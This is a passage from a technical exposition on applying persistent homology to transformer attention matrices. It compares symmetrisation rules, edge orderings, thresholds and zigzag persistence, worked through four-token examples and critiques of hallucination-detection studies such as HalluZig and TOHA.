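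Merging the prompt does not remove a sink at the start token, because that token is part of the prompt. A response token may therefore count as close to the prompt only because it attends to the start token. If every response token gives the start token at least half of its attention, each joins the forest by that edge. The score is then r minus the total attention that the response gives to the start token, and the content of the prompt does not affect it. High scores are supposed to indicate hallucination, so such a head would flag answers that give the start token unusually little attention.

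Bazarova and colleagues single out the first token in their analysis, and also test attention to that token alone as a detector. A further check is to leave the start token out of the prompt and recompute the forest. In the example, suppose token 1 is a start token. Without it, token 4's attention is only .21 to the rest of the prompt and .24 to token 3, so token 4 joins through token 3 at .76 instead of .55 and no longer links directly to the prompt. The score rises from .88 to 1.09.

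## Turning two-way attention weights into one edge weight

After the choice of tokens, each pair still has two weights, one in each direction, and an edge in an undirected complex can carry only one. In the four-token example, token 1 gives token 2 .60 of its attention and gets .15 back. The first barcode used the .60 and ignored the .15. Other rules combine the two numbers differently, and some of them remove the loop. (Complexes built from directed edges avoid this step.)

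### Four rules

Perez and Reinauer describe the step as a function f that gives the same result whichever weight comes first. The edge between tokens i and j then enters at 1 − f(w_ij, w_ji). They tried four functions:

- maximum: the larger of w_ij and w_ji
- minimum: the smaller of the two
- mean: (w_ij + w_ji) / 2
- product: w_ij · w_ji

Several groups use the maximum of the two weights, including Kushnareva and colleagues, whose rule produced the first barcode. TopoHuBERT's *Computing topological features of a graph/point cloud* (2023) applies the same rule to HuBERT, a speech model. AlMarri uses the mean.

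The rules differ in what an edge implies about two tokens. At a threshold t, the maximum keeps a pair if either token gives the other at least t, while the minimum keeps it only if both do. With t = .25, the maximum keeps five of the six pairs in the example, and the minimum keeps only 2–3, whose weights are .50 and .30. The mean keeps a pair if the two weights add up to at least 2t, so a strong weight can make up for a weak one. The product is stricter, and equals the probability that i and j would pick each other if each token picked one token at random according to its attention weights.

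It is easy to apply the wrong rule by accident, because a larger weight means a smaller distance:

1 − max(w_ij, w_ji) = min(1 − w_ij, 1 − w_ji)

Converting attention to distances and then taking the maximum is equivalent to using the minimum rule on the attention weights. The result also depends on the direction of the filtration. Snopov and Golubinsky (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, use a BERT-type model to look for security flaws in C code. They take the maximum of the two attention weights, but they describe an edge as appearing once the threshold is greater than both. Taken literally, this treats attention as a distance, so an edge enters early only if both weights are low. The finite H0 bars of the four-token example would then sum to .90 instead of 1.35.

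### The four-token matrix under each rule

The rules give these edge weights:

| Pair | Two weights | Maximum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | .60, .15 | .60 | .375 | .15 | .090 |
| 2–3 | .50, .30 | .50 | .400 | .30 | .150 |
| 3–4 | .55, .24 | .55 | .395 | .24 | .132 |
| 1–4 | .10, .45 | .45 | .275 | .10 | .045 |
| 2–4 | .25, .21 | .25 | .230 | .21 | .0525 |
| 1–3 | .20, .05 | .20 | .125 | .05 | .010 |

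With triangles filled in as before, the barcodes are:

| Rule | Order in which edges enter | Finite H0 bars | Sum | H1 bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1–2, 3–4, 2–3, 1–4, 2–4, 1–3 | .40, .45, .50 | 1.35 | .55 to .75 |
| Mean | 2–3, 3–4, 1–2, 1–4, 2–4, 1–3 | .60, .605, .625 | 1.83 | .725 to .77 |
| Minimum | 2–3, 3–4, 2–4, 1–2, 1–4, 1–3 | .70, .76, .85 | 2.31 | none |
| Product | 2–3, 3–4, 1–2, 2–4, 1–4, 1–3 | .85, .868, .91 | 2.63 | none |

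All four rules have the same maximum spanning tree, the chain 1–2–3–4, so their H0 bars differ only because the weights on its edges differ. The order of the four sums follows from the rules themselves. Attention weights never exceed 1, so for every pair the product is at most the minimum, the minimum at most the mean, and the mean at most the maximum. An edge therefore never enters later under the maximum than under another rule, and components never merge later. The sum for the mean, 1.83, is halfway between the sums for the maximum and the minimum because the maximum and minimum rules share a tree. If their trees differed, it would be above the halfway point.

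Loops follow no such order. The square 1–2–3–4 forms a loop only if its last side, 1–4, enters before the diagonal 2–4. The side's two attention weights, .10 and .45, differ much more than the diagonal's, .25 and .21. Under the maximum, the side has weight .45 and the diagonal .25, so the side enters first and the loop's bar has length .20. Under the mean, the side still enters first, but the weights are .275 and .23, so the bar shrinks to .045. Under the minimum, the weights are .10 and .21, so the diagonal enters first and immediately fills in the triangle 2–3–4.

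The product reverses the mean's order because it penalises uneven pairs:

w_ij · w_ji = (mean)² − (half the difference)²

For the side this is .275² − .175² = .045, and for the diagonal it is .23² − .02² = .0525.

The product also makes small weights much smaller. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each about .008, and the product of two such weights is about .00006. In long texts, most edges weighted by the product therefore enter the filtration very close to 1, and a threshold that suits the maximum may leave no edges. This may be why the product did worst of the four rules when Perez and Reinauer classified film reviews, which were their longest texts on average.

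### Hubs and other one-sided attention

The maximum, minimum and mean agree exactly when w_ij = w_ji. They disagree most when one token attends strongly to another and receives little attention in return. The most common example is an attention sink. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, describe start tokens in Llama models that typically receive 30–40% of another token's attention. In BERT and the related model XLM-RoBERTa, they find that both the first and last tokens act as sinks.

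A hub that receives strong attention from many tokens cannot attend strongly to all of them, because its own row sums to one. Under the minimum rule, an edge to the hub can weigh no more than the hub's attention to the token at the other end. The n − 1 edges to the hub therefore have a total weight of at most 1 and an average of at most 1/(n − 1), which is below .008 for 128 tokens. Under the maximum rule, every edge to the hub could have a weight near 1.

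Unlike a hub, a chain can survive the minimum rule. Kushnareva and colleagues (2021) distinguish a "vertical" attention pattern, in which many tokens attend to one, from a "diagonal" pattern that runs along the sentence. If every token in a chain gives about half of its attention to each neighbour, the minimum rule keeps the chain, with edge weights near 0.5. If every token attends only to the one before it, the chain disappears, as a hub does. The maximum rule would give a mutual chain and a one-way chain the same edge weights whenever the larger weight in each pair of neighbours was the same.

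Removing a hub can also reveal a loop. Suppose four text tokens form a ring around a fifth, the hub. Each ring token gives .50 of its attention to the hub, .20 to each of its two neighbours, .05 to the token opposite and .05 to itself. The hub gives .10 to each ring token and keeps .60.

| Rule | Edges to the hub | Edges around the ring | Sum of finite H0 bars | H1 bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | .50 | .20 | 2.00 | none |
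| Mean | .30 | .20 | 2.80 | none |
| Minimum | .10 | .20 | 3.30 | .80 to .90 |
| Product | .05 | .04 | 3.80 | none |

Under the maximum, the hub has an edge to every token by .50, so each ring edge completes a filled triangle as soon as it enters. Under the minimum, the ring closes first and remains a loop until the hub's edges enter at .90. In the four-token example, by contrast, only the maximum gave a loop. Neither rule produces more loops in general, because the maximum can create loops from one-way links and the minimum can leave open loops that a hub would otherwise fill.

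The earlier limit on the length of loops, 1 − 2λ for a sink that gets at least a share λ of every other token's attention, holds for the maximum. Under the mean, an edge to the sink may weigh as little as λ/2, so a loop can last until 1 − λ/2. But it also has to start later. An unfilled loop has at least four tokens, so it contains three in a row, a, c and b, none of which is the sink. Each of these has at most 1 − λ left for tokens other than the sink, so the mean weights of the edges a–c and c–b add up to at most 1.5(1 − λ). The weaker edge then weighs at most .75(1 − λ), and the loop cannot appear before 1 − .75(1 − λ). Subtracting this from 1 − λ/2 gives the limit for the mean:

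.75 − 1.25λ

A sink that takes 40% of every other token's attention then limits loops to a length of .25, compared with .20 under the maximum. To rule loops out, a sink must take 60% of that attention instead of half. Under the minimum, edges a–c and c–b can weigh no more than the attention token c gives to a and b, respectively. Token c has at most 1 − λ to divide between the two, so no loop appears before (1 + λ)/2. However, the sink's edges can enter arbitrarily close to 1, so a loop can last from (1 + λ)/2 almost to the end of the filtration. With a 40% sink, a loop can have a length of up to .30.

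### Causal masks

Under a causal mask, one of the two weights in each pair is zero. If w is the other weight, the maximum gives w, the mean gives w/2, and both the minimum and the product give zero.

The maximum therefore returns the original weights. The mean halves them all without changing their order, so an edge that entered at d now enters at (1 + d)/2. The minimum and product leave no edges of positive weight. All edges then enter together at 1, and the H0 sum is n − 1 whatever the head has computed. The causally masked version of the four-token matrix gives:

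| Rule | Finite H0 bars | Sum | H1 bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | .33, .40, .55 | 1.28 | .76 to .79 |
| Mean | .67, .70, .775 | 2.14 | .88 to .895 |
| Minimum or product | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | none |

Results from comparing these rules on BERT do not carry over to text-generating models. The four rules can produce four different graphs in BERT, but under a causal mask two of them produce the same graph with edge weights on different scales, and the other two produce no edges. Perez and Reinauer found that the minimum works about as well as the maximum on most BERT tasks, but on Llama the minimum would produce no edges.

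The choice between maximum, minimum and mean may also matter less for BERT than for most models. The more symmetric a head is, the less the choice matters, and BERT is trained on context from both sides. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Saponati and colleagues in which such training made attention more symmetric, while training to predict the next token made it more directional.

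Studies of text-generating models can omit a rule for combining the two weights. For TOHA, Bazarova and colleagues use 1 − w_ij as the edge weight. *HalluZig* averages the heads in each layer and draws edges for the largest weights. In both cases, only one weight per pair of tokens is nonzero.

But it still matters which half of the matrix the software reads. Given a dense matrix, *giotto ph*, a parallel version of the barcode program Ripser, ignores everything below the diagonal, which is where a causally masked matrix has its weights. Without symmetrisation, the program would read only zeros, so every edge would enter at 1, as under the minimum rule.

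The mistake is harder to notice with BERT because it may not show up in the H0 bars. In the unmasked four-token matrix, the weights above the diagonal are .60, .20, .10, .50, .25 and .55. They give the same H0 bars as the maximum, with a sum of 1.35, but the loop is missing because edge 1–4 has a weight of .10 instead of .45.

This could affect how we read a comparison by Ruscio and colleagues. They ran Ripser on a distance matrix defined as one minus the attention matrix, and their description of the method doesn't mention symmetrisation. In Llama-3.2-3B, they report no loops and about 26.4 components in every layer. In XLM-RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, they find about 20 loops in the early layers. They attribute the contrast to different kinds of attention sink, with Llama's attention forming a star around the start token.

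A strong sink suppresses loops, so their explanation may be right. But a program that read only the empty half of a causal matrix would also find no loops and a constant number of components. The sentences had between 6 and 50 tokens, so 26.4 is a plausible average token count.

This suspicion could be correct even though the H0 bars vary in length between Llama's layers. The diagonal of the distance matrix holds 1 − w_ii, and programs of this kind can use these diagonal entries as the values at which points enter the filtration. Each finite bar would then be as long as some token's attention to itself, which can vary from layer to layer. Recomputing the Llama barcodes with the maximum rule would show whether the contrast is real.

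### What symmetrising cannot restore

None of the four rules preserves which token gave the larger weight. Swapping w_ij and w_ji in every pair leaves all the edge weights, and so the barcode, unchanged. Dahlem and colleagues prove more generally that a measure based on a matrix's spectrum cannot show which way attention flows if transposing the matrix leaves the measure unchanged.

Taking the mean can hide a cycle of attention as well as the direction of each edge. AlMarri gives an example with three tokens that each spread their attention evenly, so every weight is one third. Token 1 then shifts an amount ε of its attention from token 3 to token 2, token 2 shifts the same amount from token 1 to token 3, and token 3 shifts it from token 2 to token 1. Attention now circulates from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, but the mean for each pair is still one third, and both finite H0 bars still have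 length 2/3.

The other rules respond to this change. With ε = .2, each pair has one weight of .533 and one of .133, so the finite bars have length .467 under the maximum and .867 under the minimum. These lengths show that attention has become uneven, but they would be the same if it circulated the other way. Together, the maximum and minimum determine a pair's two weights but not which token each belongs to, while the mean gives only their sum.

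Softmax also loses information before any rule combines the two weights. It divides each row by its own total, so w_ij is a share of token i's attention and w_ji is a share of token j's. In the earlier three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 had equal scores for each other but weights of one third and one tenth. The edge weight is .333 under the maximum, .217 under the mean, .10 under the minimum and .033 under the product. A reader can't tell from any of these values that the two scores were equal.

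When the scores are equal, the maximum comes from the token whose row has the smaller total. In this example that is token 1, which has no preference among the three tokens. A strong edge can therefore mean that a token had few good alternatives rather than an especially good match.

The attention matrix does not contain enough information to recover the scores. Adding the same constant to every score in a row multiplies the row's numerators and their total by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. Many different tables of scores therefore produce the same attention matrix. In the four-token example, the weights .60 and .15 between tokens 1 and 2 are compatible with equal scores in both directions, and even with a higher score from token 2 to token 1 than the reverse.

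A causal mask makes the rows still less comparable, because token 2 divides its attention between two tokens and token 100 divides it among a hundred. Consider a masked head with no preferences, which Dahlem and colleagues also use as a reference case. Token i gives 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. Under the maximum rule, it joins all the earlier tokens at 1 − 1/i, so the finite H0 bars have lengths 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their sum is

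n − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For four tokens this is 1.92, compared with 2.25 for an unmasked head that spreads its attention evenly. In the barcode, early tokens join sooner than later ones, even though the head attends equally to all the tokens available to it.

The masked four-token matrix has the same problem. Its spanning tree includes edge 1–2, whose weight the mask raised from .15 to .60 by leaving token 2 with few tokens to attend to.

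## Ordering the edges by threshold, distance or rank

Once each pair of tokens has a single weight, we must choose the order in which edges enter the complex. Every barcode so far has ordered them by 1 − w, but researchers also describe this step as lowering a threshold, measuring a distance or ranking the edges. Most of these descriptions give the same sequence of complexes but assign different numbers to the steps, and those numbers set the lengths of the bars.

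### One sequence on several scales

Keeping the edges whose weight w is at least t is the same as keeping those whose distance 1 − w is at most 1 − t. In the four-token example under the maximum rule, a minimum weight of .45 and a maximum distance of .55 both keep edges 1–2, 3–4, 2–3 and 1–4. The two thresholds therefore give the same graph, clique complex and Betti numbers.

The formula 1 − w is not essential. If f is any strictly decreasing function, then w ≥ t exactly when f(w) ≤ f(t), so letting edges enter at f(w) produces the same complexes in the same order. A loop that opens with an edge of weight a and fills in with an edge of weight b gets a bar from f(a) to f(b). The negative logarithm, −ln w, is one such function. Numbering the edges from strongest to weakest also keeps the order. For the four tokens, the three scales give:

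| Edge value | Finite H0 bars end at | Loop | Loop length | Loop length / longest finite H0 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − w | .40, .45, .50 | .55 to .75 | .20 | .40 |
| −ln w | .51, .60, .69 | .80 to 1.39 | .59 | .85 |
| rank | 1, 2, 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 | .33 |

The same square forms the loop in all three rows. The loop looks minor compared with the H0 bars under 1 − w, but almost as large as the longest H0 bar under −ln w.

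Changing the scale doesn't change the number of bars, but it does change the sum, mean, variance and entropy of their lengths. It can also change which loop has the longest bar. Suppose one loop opens at weight .60 and fills in at .40, while another opens at .10 and fills in at .02. Their bars have lengths .20 and .08 under 1 − w, but .41 and 1.61 under −ln w, so the second loop's bar becomes the longer one. Anyone who has saved the full barcode can convert its endpoints to another scale without recomputing the barcode, but a saved sum of bar lengths cannot be converted.

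The logarithm has a natural link to the scores inside the head. Softmax divides exp(s_ij) by the row's total, which we can call Z_i, so

−ln w_ij = ln Z_i − s_ij

On the −ln w scale, two weights in the same row are exactly as far apart as their pre-softmax scores. The logarithm also spreads out the small weights. In a text of 128 tokens the average weight is 1/128, so 1 − w puts most edges in a narrow band just below 1. Under −ln w, weights of .02 and .01 are as far apart as .80 and .40.

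The disadvantage of −ln w is that it has no upper limit. Cutting infinite bars at 1 makes sense for 1 − w, which never exceeds 1, but −ln w is above 1 for every weight below about 0.37, so the same cut could fall in the middle of the barcode. An edge with weight zero gets an infinite value and never enters the filtration.

When the two weights are averaged, the edge order also depends on whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. The mean of −ln w_ij and −ln w_ji is −½ ln(w_ij · w_ji), which orders the edges as the product rule does. In the four-token example, averaging the weights first leaves a short loop, and taking logarithms first removes it. Taking the maximum or minimum gives the same edge order before or after the logarithm.

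### Rank alone

A researcher who distrusts the sizes of the attention weights can order the edges by rank alone. In *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices* (2015), the mathematical supplement to a study of correlations between neurons, Curto, Giusti and Itskov define the order complex of a symmetric matrix as a sequence of graphs. The first graph has no edges, and each later one adds an edge for the pair with the next-largest entry, until every pair is connected. They fill in the cliques and compute Betti numbers at each step.

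Two matrices have the same ordering exactly when some increasing function turns the entries of one into the entries of the other. The order complex therefore keeps exactly the information that all such functions leave unchanged. This suits biological measurements, which are often an unknown increasing function of the quantity of interest.

Attention weights fit this description less well, because softmax divides each row by its own total. Suppose one token in a four-token text has the scores 0, −1, −10 and −10, and another has 0, −2, −2 and −2. Their largest weights are .73 and .71. If the head doubled every score, these weights would become .88 and .95, and the second token's strongest edge would enter before the first token's.

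Ranking also makes small differences look as important as large ones. If a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so that weights differ only in the fourth decimal place, any loop has a bar of almost no length under 1 − w. By rank, the same loop could last for hundreds of the 8,128 steps possible for a 128-token text. Curto and colleagues compare the whole curve of Betti numbers, rather than single long bars, with the curves that random matrices and matrices of distances produce. They can tell these two kinds of matrix apart with about 100 rows. A study of attention could use the same method. Dividing each step number by the number of pairs would put texts of different lengths on one scale, on which the example's loop runs from .67 to .83.

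### Attention weights are not distances

Programs such as Ripser commonly take a distance matrix as input, so researchers tend to call 1 − w a distance, as Ruscio and colleagues do. The name is harmless unless someone takes it literally. Snopov and Golubinsky are wrong to write that symmetrising an attention matrix lets us interpret it as the distance matrix of a set of points in Euclidean space.

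Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Suppose two tokens each give .90 of their attention to a third token and .05 to each other. Under the maximum rule the three weights are .90, .90 and .05, so the "distances" are .10, .10 and .95. The route through the third token has length .20, far less than the direct .95. Any strong attention sink can produce this pattern. The inequality also fails with the logarithm, which gives .11, .11 and 3.00.

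A matrix can also satisfy every triangle inequality and still not come from points in Euclidean space, as in the four-token example. In Euclidean space, the sum of the squared sides of a quadrilateral is at least the sum of its squared diagonals. In the quadrilateral 1–2–3–4, the sides are .40, .50, .45 and .55, whose squares sum to .915, but the diagonals are .80 and .75, whose squares sum to 1.2025.

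The filtration can still be computed, because it does not need the triangle inequality. AlMarri notes this for H0, and it also holds for loops. A filtration only requires that no simplex enters before its faces. In a clique complex, a simplex enters at the largest value among its edges. The edges of a face are also edges of the simplex, so the face cannot enter later. This holds for any symmetric table of numbers. Without true distances, we lose the geometric interpretation and the methods that save time by dropping points and use the triangle inequality to limit the error.

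Replacing each value with the length of the shortest path between the two tokens makes the triangle inequality hold. *TopoFormer* (2026), a paper on machine learning for graphs, distinguishes between filtrations built from such graph distances and those that use a function on the edges directly. It describes the distance-based kind as typically heavy to compute.

Replacing each distance with the shortest-path length would reduce the .95 above to .20. This leaves the H0 bars unchanged, because a path no longer than r contains only edges no longer than r, so its ends are already connected at r. But it can change loops. In the four-token example, the 1 − w distances stay the same, but under −ln w the path from token 1 to token 3 through token 2 has length 1.20, while the direct edge has length 1.61. The loop therefore fills in at 1.20 instead of 1.39. So with shortest paths, the choice between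 1 − w and −ln w can change the complexes as well as the values assigned to them.

### How far noise can move a bar

The stability theorem is the main reason to trust a barcode computed from slightly noisy weights. If no edge value changes by more than ε, one can pair bars of the old barcode with bars of the new one so that paired endpoints differ by at most ε and every unpaired bar has length at most 2ε. The theorem does not require the edge values to satisfy the triangle inequality.

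The example shows that the bound is tight. Its loop has length .20, and it disappears if edge 1–4 falls from .45 to .35 and edge 2–4 rises from .25 to .35, a change of .10 each.

Under 1 − w with the maximum, minimum or mean, an edge value cannot change by more than the attention weights do, so an error of .001 in the weights moves the endpoints of the bars by at most .001. Under −ln w there is no such guarantee. Reducing a weight from .0002 to .0001 moves its edge by .69, as much as reducing it from .80 to .40. The slope of −ln w is −1/w, which steepens without limit as w approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of the weight error ε bounds the change for all weights. If every weight is at least δ, the theorem gives a bound of ε/δ. For δ = 1/128 this is 128ε, but attention matrices for real texts contain much smaller weights.

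The logarithm is more stable if we measure the noise in the scores. If no score changes by more than η, then ln Z_i also changes by at most η, so −ln w_ij changes by at most 2η, however small the weight is. The same noise changes 1 − w by at most η/2. So 1 − w is stable against both kinds of noise, though partly because it barely distinguishes weak weights. Ranks have no comparable guarantee, because when thousands of weights are nearly equal, a tiny change can move an edge past most of them.

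### Fixed thresholds

A full filtration uses every threshold, but some studies use only a few. Kushnareva and colleagues did both in their work on machine-written text. Besides the barcode features, they counted components, loops and edges at a fixed list of thresholds and gave the classifier all the counts together. The fixed-threshold features reached accuracies of 86.9%, 59.6% and 63.0% on the three datasets. These were 2.7 and 1.5 points higher than the barcode features on the first and third datasets, and 0.7 points lower on the second. The results show that a short list of thresholds can be good enough for this task, but they do not isolate the effect of using fewer thresholds, because the fixed-threshold group also included counts of directed cycles and other properties of the directed graph.

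A short list of thresholds can also miss a feature. The loop in the four-token example exists only for thresholds above .25 and up to .45, so someone who tested only .10, .25 and .50 would not find it in the clique complex.

High thresholds leave few edges, because each row of the attention matrix sums to one. For a threshold t, each row has at most 1/t entries of t or more, so under the maximum rule a text of n tokens has at most n/t edges. For 128 tokens and a threshold of .10, that is 1,280 of 8,128 possible edges.

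At thresholds above .50, each token has at most one outgoing edge. A component with k tokens therefore has at most k edges and, by the formula b1 = edges − vertices + b0, at most one loop. Each token on that loop must use its one outgoing edge to reach the next, so attention runs around the loop in one direction. This is impossible with the causal mask used in text-generating models, because the earliest token on the loop cannot attend to any of the others. In these models, thresholds above .50 can therefore be used to study how tokens form groups, but they never produce loops.

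The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the length of the text. Ruscio and colleagues computed several graph measures, separately from their barcodes, at seven thresholds from .001 to .2, on sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. An unmasked head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token .167 in a 6-token sentence and .02 in a 50-token one. At a threshold of .1, its graph is complete for the short sentence and empty for the long one. Setting the threshold to a multiple of the average weight, 1/n, avoids this. On the logarithmic scale, the same correction subtracts ln n from every edge value, which leaves the lengths of the H1 bars unchanged.

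Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, tested how much a threshold matters for a different kind of detector. Their method, CHARM, trains a neural network on the attention graph of a text-generating model and computes no homology. It keeps an edge if the weight exceeds the threshold in any head of any layer. On a question-answering dataset, they measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher for better detectors:

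| Threshold | Average number of edges | Share of edges removed | Area under the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 1,119 | 99.3% | 38.4 |
| .1 | 7,459 | 95.2% | 41.0 |
| .05 | 14,884 | 90.6% | 40.3 |
| .01 | 58,999 | 64.5% | 40.3 |
| .001 | 197,785 | 2.6% | 40.1 |

The threshold hardly affects CHARM, but this doesn't show that Betti numbers would be equally robust. CHARM receives the attention weights as well as the edges, so it can learn to ignore weak links, whereas a loop count treats all edges alike. Lowering the threshold from .05 to .01 adds about 44,000 edges on average, and in a graph without filled triangles, nearly every one would add a loop.

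### Percentile cuts and HalluZig

Another option is to keep a fixed share of the edges instead of all edges above a fixed weight. This is the same as stopping the order complex at one step, so the result depends only on the rank of the weights. *HalluZig* does this to compare the layers of a text-generating model. It averages the heads in each layer, then keeps the top 10% of that layer's averaged weights as edges.

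Averaging makes the computation feasible, but it can hide a specialised head. If only one of a layer's 32 heads links two tokens, with a weight of .90, the average weight is .028. The paper lists this as a limitation. It is also unclear whether the 10% refers to all matrix entries or only to possible edges. Almost half the entries of a causally masked matrix are zero, so 10% of all entries would be about 20% of the possible edges.

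An ordinary filtration only adds edges, but an edge in one layer may be missing from the next. *HalluZig* therefore uses zigzag persistence, an extension of persistent homology in which edges can also be removed. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts the union of their graphs. It moves from one layer to the next by adding the new layer's edges, then removing those that only the old layer had. Each bar then spans a range of layers instead of a range of attention weights.

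Suppose one layer keeps the four sides of the square 1–2–3–4, and the next keeps 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and the diagonal 2–4. Each graph has four edges and one loop, since *HalluZig* does not fill in triangles, and the union of the two graphs has two loops. The bar of the triangle 2–3–4 begins in the union, and the square's bar ends when edge 1–4 is then removed. If the second layer had kept the square, a single bar would have covered both layers.

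For a text of a given length, a percentile cut nearly fixes the number of loops (b1) in each layer. Without filled triangles, b1 equals edges minus tokens plus components, and the cut sets the number of edges from the number of tokens. Keeping 10% of all pairs among 300 tokens gives 4,485 edges, so b1 is 4,185 plus the number of components. If every other token has an edge to the same sink token, there is one component, and b1 depends only on the token count. Any further information in the zigzag barcode must come from which edges carry over between layers. The number of bars still reflects text length, and the published comparisons include no baseline that uses length alone.

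The cut also weakens the protection offered by the stability result for zigzag persistence that *HalluZig* appeals to, because an arbitrarily small change in weight can push an edge below the top 10%. If a loop lasts nine layers and one of its edges narrowly misses the cut in the middle layer, the loop's bar splits into two bars of about four layers each. *HalluZig* discards bars shorter than five layers, so the loop would vanish from the data.

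#### Scores and best runs

The method summarizes the loop bars as a persistence image (a small heat map), a single entropy value, or a curve of Betti numbers. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then predicts whether a response contains a hallucination. Humans labeled the FAVA and RAGTruth datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the question-answering datasets TruthfulQA and NQ-Open.

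The main results are the best of several runs with different random seeds, and an appendix gives the average of five runs. The table compares the ROC AUC of persistence images with that of a simpler attention score from LLM-Check, an earlier method.

| Dataset and model | LLM-Check | Best run | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7b | .723 | .821 | .787 ± .03 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8b | .682 | .826 | .789 ± .03 |
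| FAVA, Vicuna-7b | .717 | .833 | .792 ± .03 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | .541 | .733 | .659 ± .04 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3b | .581 | .641 | .621 ± .02 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8b | .556 | .730 | .683 ± .03 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3b | .546 | .712 | .673 ± .02 |

Choosing the best run instead of averaging adds .02 to .07 to the score, but even the averages are above LLM-Check in every row. On RAGTruth, which has a fixed train-test split, persistence images score .73 to .74 and LLM-Check scores .54 to .60.

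To test whether the links between layers matter, *HalluZig* compares the full method with ordinary persistent homology computed on each layer separately. The full method does better on every measure, including by 12.78 points on F1, which combines precision and recall.

F1 is a poor guide to the size of this advantage. Most of the reported accuracies and detection rates on FAVA are consistent with a test set of 92 passages, 56 of them hallucinations. On such a set, flagging every passage would give an F1 of 2 · 56 / (56 + 92), or 75.7%. The highest F1 that *HalluZig* reports on FAVA is 82.4%. The layer-by-layer version scored below 70%, which is worse than flagging everything if the comparison used these passages. Its classifier could have set a bad cut-off between the two classes, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that single layers contain so much less information. Linking the layers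 probably helps, because the linked version also leads on the other measures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

#### Does the percentage matter?

*HalluZig* tested four percentages. With the five-layer minimum for bars, the ROC AUC was:

| Share of weights kept | Persistence image | Entropy | Betti curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .715 | .748 | .742 |
| 10% | .734 | .670 | .700 |
| 20% | .728 | .744 | .728 |
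| 30% | .735 | .754 | .758 |

The percentage made little difference for persistence images, whose accuracy was either 65.2% or 66.3%, a gap of one passage in 92. For the other two summaries, the chosen 10% was the worst of the four percentages. It was again the worst for both with a nine-layer minimum, and entropy fell to .592.

The paper justifies 10% as a balance between performance and computation, which is reasonable for the persistence images. The dip at 10% is harder to explain as a real effect, since 5% and 20% both gave better results. With so few test passages, it may be chance. Repeating the test over several random splits of the data would show whether entropy and Betti curves depend on the cutoff.

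### When the points are heads

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) applies persistent homology to attention matrices by treating each head, rather than each token, as a point. For a text of T tokens, it writes out the attention matrix of every head in the last 15 layers as a list of T² numbers. It then computes the Euclidean distances between these lists and builds a Vietoris–Rips complex, the clique complex of the graph that joins heads whose distance is within a growing threshold.

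Here the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and there is no need to symmetrise because w_ij and w_ji are separate entries in the list. A short H0 bar means that two heads, or two groups of heads, have similar attention patterns, but it does not indicate whether any tokens are strongly linked.

Mason and Anand add up the lengths of the H0 bars and call the total fragmentation. They compare answers to four kinds of question:

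| Kind of question | Fragmentation | Mean H1 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but implausible facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible fabrications | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious fabrications | 12.4 | 0.3 |

The differences are large, but the table omits sample sizes and measures of spread. Text length may also confound the comparison. Two rows of attention weights can differ by at most √2, so two heads can be at most √(2T) apart, a limit that grows with the text length T. Mason and Anand observe that fabricated answers tend to be longer. They balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers within each category of question, but lengths may still differ between categories.

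The scale of the numbers is also puzzling. A model with 32 heads per layer has 480 points and 479 finite H0 bars. If their lengths total 2.3, the average bar is about .005 long, which is implausibly small for distances between whole attention matrices. The published description probably leaves out a scaling step. Mason and Anand present the analysis as an illustration in an appendix, and their main argument does not depend on it.

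## Adding triangles: graph or clique complex

Once the edges have an order, a researcher building an undirected complex can either leave it as a graph or fill in every set of mutually linked tokens, which gives the clique complex used in most of the examples so far. Perez and Reinauer tried both, under the names "Ordinary" and "MultiDim".

The choice between a graph and a clique complex affects loops and cavities but not the H0 bars, because filling in a triangle adds no edges. For example, Bazarova and colleagues define the TOHA score with a Vietoris–Rips complex but use only its H0 bars, so a bare graph would give the same score.

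### Loops in a bare graph

Without filled triangles, H1 bars never end, so only their starting points can differ between texts.

Each new edge in a graph does one of two things. It either joins two components, which lowers b0 by one, or links two tokens that a path already connects, which raises b1 by one. In both cases b1 − b0 goes up by one. Before any edges enter, b1 is zero and b0 is the number of vertices, which gives the formula used earlier:

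b1 = edges − vertices + b0

For texts of equal length, b1 therefore adds only the edge count to what b0 already provides. Similarly, the H1 barcode adds only the weights of the edges outside the maximum spanning tree, each of which starts a bar at one minus its weight. The graph of a 128-token text has 8,128 edges, of which 127 are in the tree, so it has 8,001 H1 bars whatever the attention weights are.

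If we cut the endless bars at 1, as Perez and Reinauer do, a bar that starts at 1 − w has length w. With M again standing for the total weight of the tree,

sum of the H1 bars = total weight of all edges − M

In the four-token example under the maximum rule, this is 2.55 − 1.65 = .90. Every row sums to one, so under the mean rule the total edge weight is (n − D)/2, where D is the total attention that tokens give to themselves. The H1 sum is then (n − D)/2 − M and the H0 sum is (n − 1) − M, so n, D and either sum determine the other.

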